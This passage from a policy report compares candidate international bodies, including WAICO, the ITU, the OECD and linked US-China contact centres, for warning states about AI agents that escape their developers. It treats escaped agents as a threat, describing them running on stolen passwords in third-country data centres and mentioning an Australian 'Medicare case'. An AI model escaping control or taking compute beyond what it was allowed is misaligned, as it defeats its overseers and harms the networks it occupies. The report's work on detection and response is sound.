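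The ITU's record on security is less encouraging. From 2008 it backed a cyber response centre in Malaysia that more than 100 countries joined, but response teams still relied mainly on FIRST and direct contacts. In 2012 the United States and more than 50 other countries refused to sign a revised ITU treaty, partly because they feared it would extend government control over the internet. The agency also lacks experience with frontier models, although it surveys AI policy in publications such as *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

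China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists 37 members by August: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean and three in Europe. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) lists 38 in November, when China became the first to ratify. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

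None of the functions that Magliveras lists for WAICO covers warnings or emergencies, and the organisation is limited to civilian AI. But its Council can create subsidiary bodies, so members could add a warning desk without a new treaty. The Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those voting, with at least two thirds of members present. If all 38 signatories joined, 18 votes could be enough. Annual meetings would be too slow for an emergency, so the Council would have to let the desk act on its own. WAICO may also accept money from companies with the Council's approval, which would create a conflict of interest if it had to judge those companies' reports.

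Nobody appears to have proposed WAICO as a global warning system. China promotes it mainly as a way to meet the needs of developing countries, and the United States is unlikely to send confidential reports to an organisation based in Shanghai.

Linked bilateral centres, built on the notification agreements that Just Security recommends, would avoid the need for a global body. But connecting every pair of states directly would take ten lines for five states, 190 for 20, and 18,528 for the UN's 193 members. States could relay warnings instead, but the original sender might forbid it, and each relay would add delay.

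The next table is one interpretation of how the candidates compare as they stand in December 2026.

| Candidate | Desk at all hours | Technical judgement | Trust of both powers | Unofficial reports | Confidentiality | Power to convene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agency | Would need building | Would need recruiting | Unlikely | Depends on treaty | Depends on treaty | Depends on treaty |
| UN panel and dialogue | No | Yes, on research | China more than the US | Can read them, cannot demand answers | Not designed for secrets | Yearly meetings |
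| Institutes' network | No | Yes | China is outside | Possible, no right to answers | Among members | Voluntary |
| OECD | No | Partly | China is outside | Yes, from the news | Partly | Voluntary |
| ITU | Not for AI | Telecoms, not AI models | Partly | No | Partly | Limited |
| WAICO | No | Not yet | The US is outside | Not settled | Not settled | Possible |
| Linked centres | Yes for nuclear notices, unknown for AI | Through national agencies | Yes, for agreed messages | Yes, from each state's own sources | Yes | Only between partners |

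The linked centres come closest to being able to run such a system, mainly because they require the least from Washington and Beijing. Their biggest gap is technical judgement, which national AI institutes could supply. If the American and Chinese institutes each had an engineer on call for their country's contact point, the two governments could compare technical evidence without joining the same organisation.

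### A few states or all of them

An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the developers whose agents might escape. Two governments can also agree on a text faster than 193 can, and two duty offices can keep a secret more easily than a large membership. A small arrangement can grow later. In 1997 the G8, a group of large economies, set up a 24-hour network of police contacts for computer crime. A 2001 cybercrime convention requires its members to have such contacts, and it now has more than 80 parties, although China is not one of them.

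Guterres said at the Shanghai conference in July that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). A Chinese research institute contrasts WAICO's open membership with what it sees as American reliance on export controls and exclusive small groups, according to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. China has nevertheless agreed to a bilateral channel, so its cooperation does not depend on open membership.

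The practical argument for wider membership is stronger. An escaped agent needs computers, and many that it could use are in third countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule covering data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop China from using advanced American chips there. An agent with stolen passwords might try to use the same chips, and neither Washington nor Beijing can give orders to those data centres. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil are WAICO members. The US-China channel would not have helped Australia in the Medicare case either.

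States without frontier developers would need several things from a warning system:

- Warnings that staff without AI expertise can use, such as a list of addresses to block.
- An office that will ask every frontier developer, on their behalf, whose agent is on their servers.
- Engineers who can help remove the agent, on terms agreed beforehand.
- A say in what counts as serious, since losing one hospital network could be a national emergency in a small country.
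- Some protection against other countries cutting off their networks when they report an agent.

Training would meet only part of this need. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from a research centre at Tsinghua University, highlights an offer of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. Trained staff would understand a warning better but would still need someone to send it. Microsoft's *Global Governance* lists monitoring and response as one international goal and broad access to AI as another, and a government could easily get access to AI without getting monitoring and response.

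Supporters of a small start could reply that a state does not have to join a system to receive its warnings. The 1986 nuclear convention requires parties to warn any state that may be physically affected, even if it has not joined. Washington and Beijing could make the same promise about AI agents. This promise would have covered Australia, but it would give other countries no right to ask questions and no say in which events qualify.

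The United States and China could also distribute warnings through groups they already belong to. The United States would inform the institutes' network, China would inform WAICO's members, and the US-China channel would connect the two groups. Kenya, which signed the WAICO agreement and helped found the institutes' network, could compare the two versions. But about 120 of the UN's 193 members, including India, have not signed the WAICO agreement and are not covered by the network's founding membership. Countries in only one group would also depend on what the United States or China chose to pass on.

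The UN's directory of cyber contact points could fill some of that gap. A government sending an AI warning could copy in each affected country's listed technical contact, without a new organisation. Affected countries would still need an office to send their questions to. The institutes' network could take this on if its members agreed to answer outsiders and China's institute did the same for Chinese developers.
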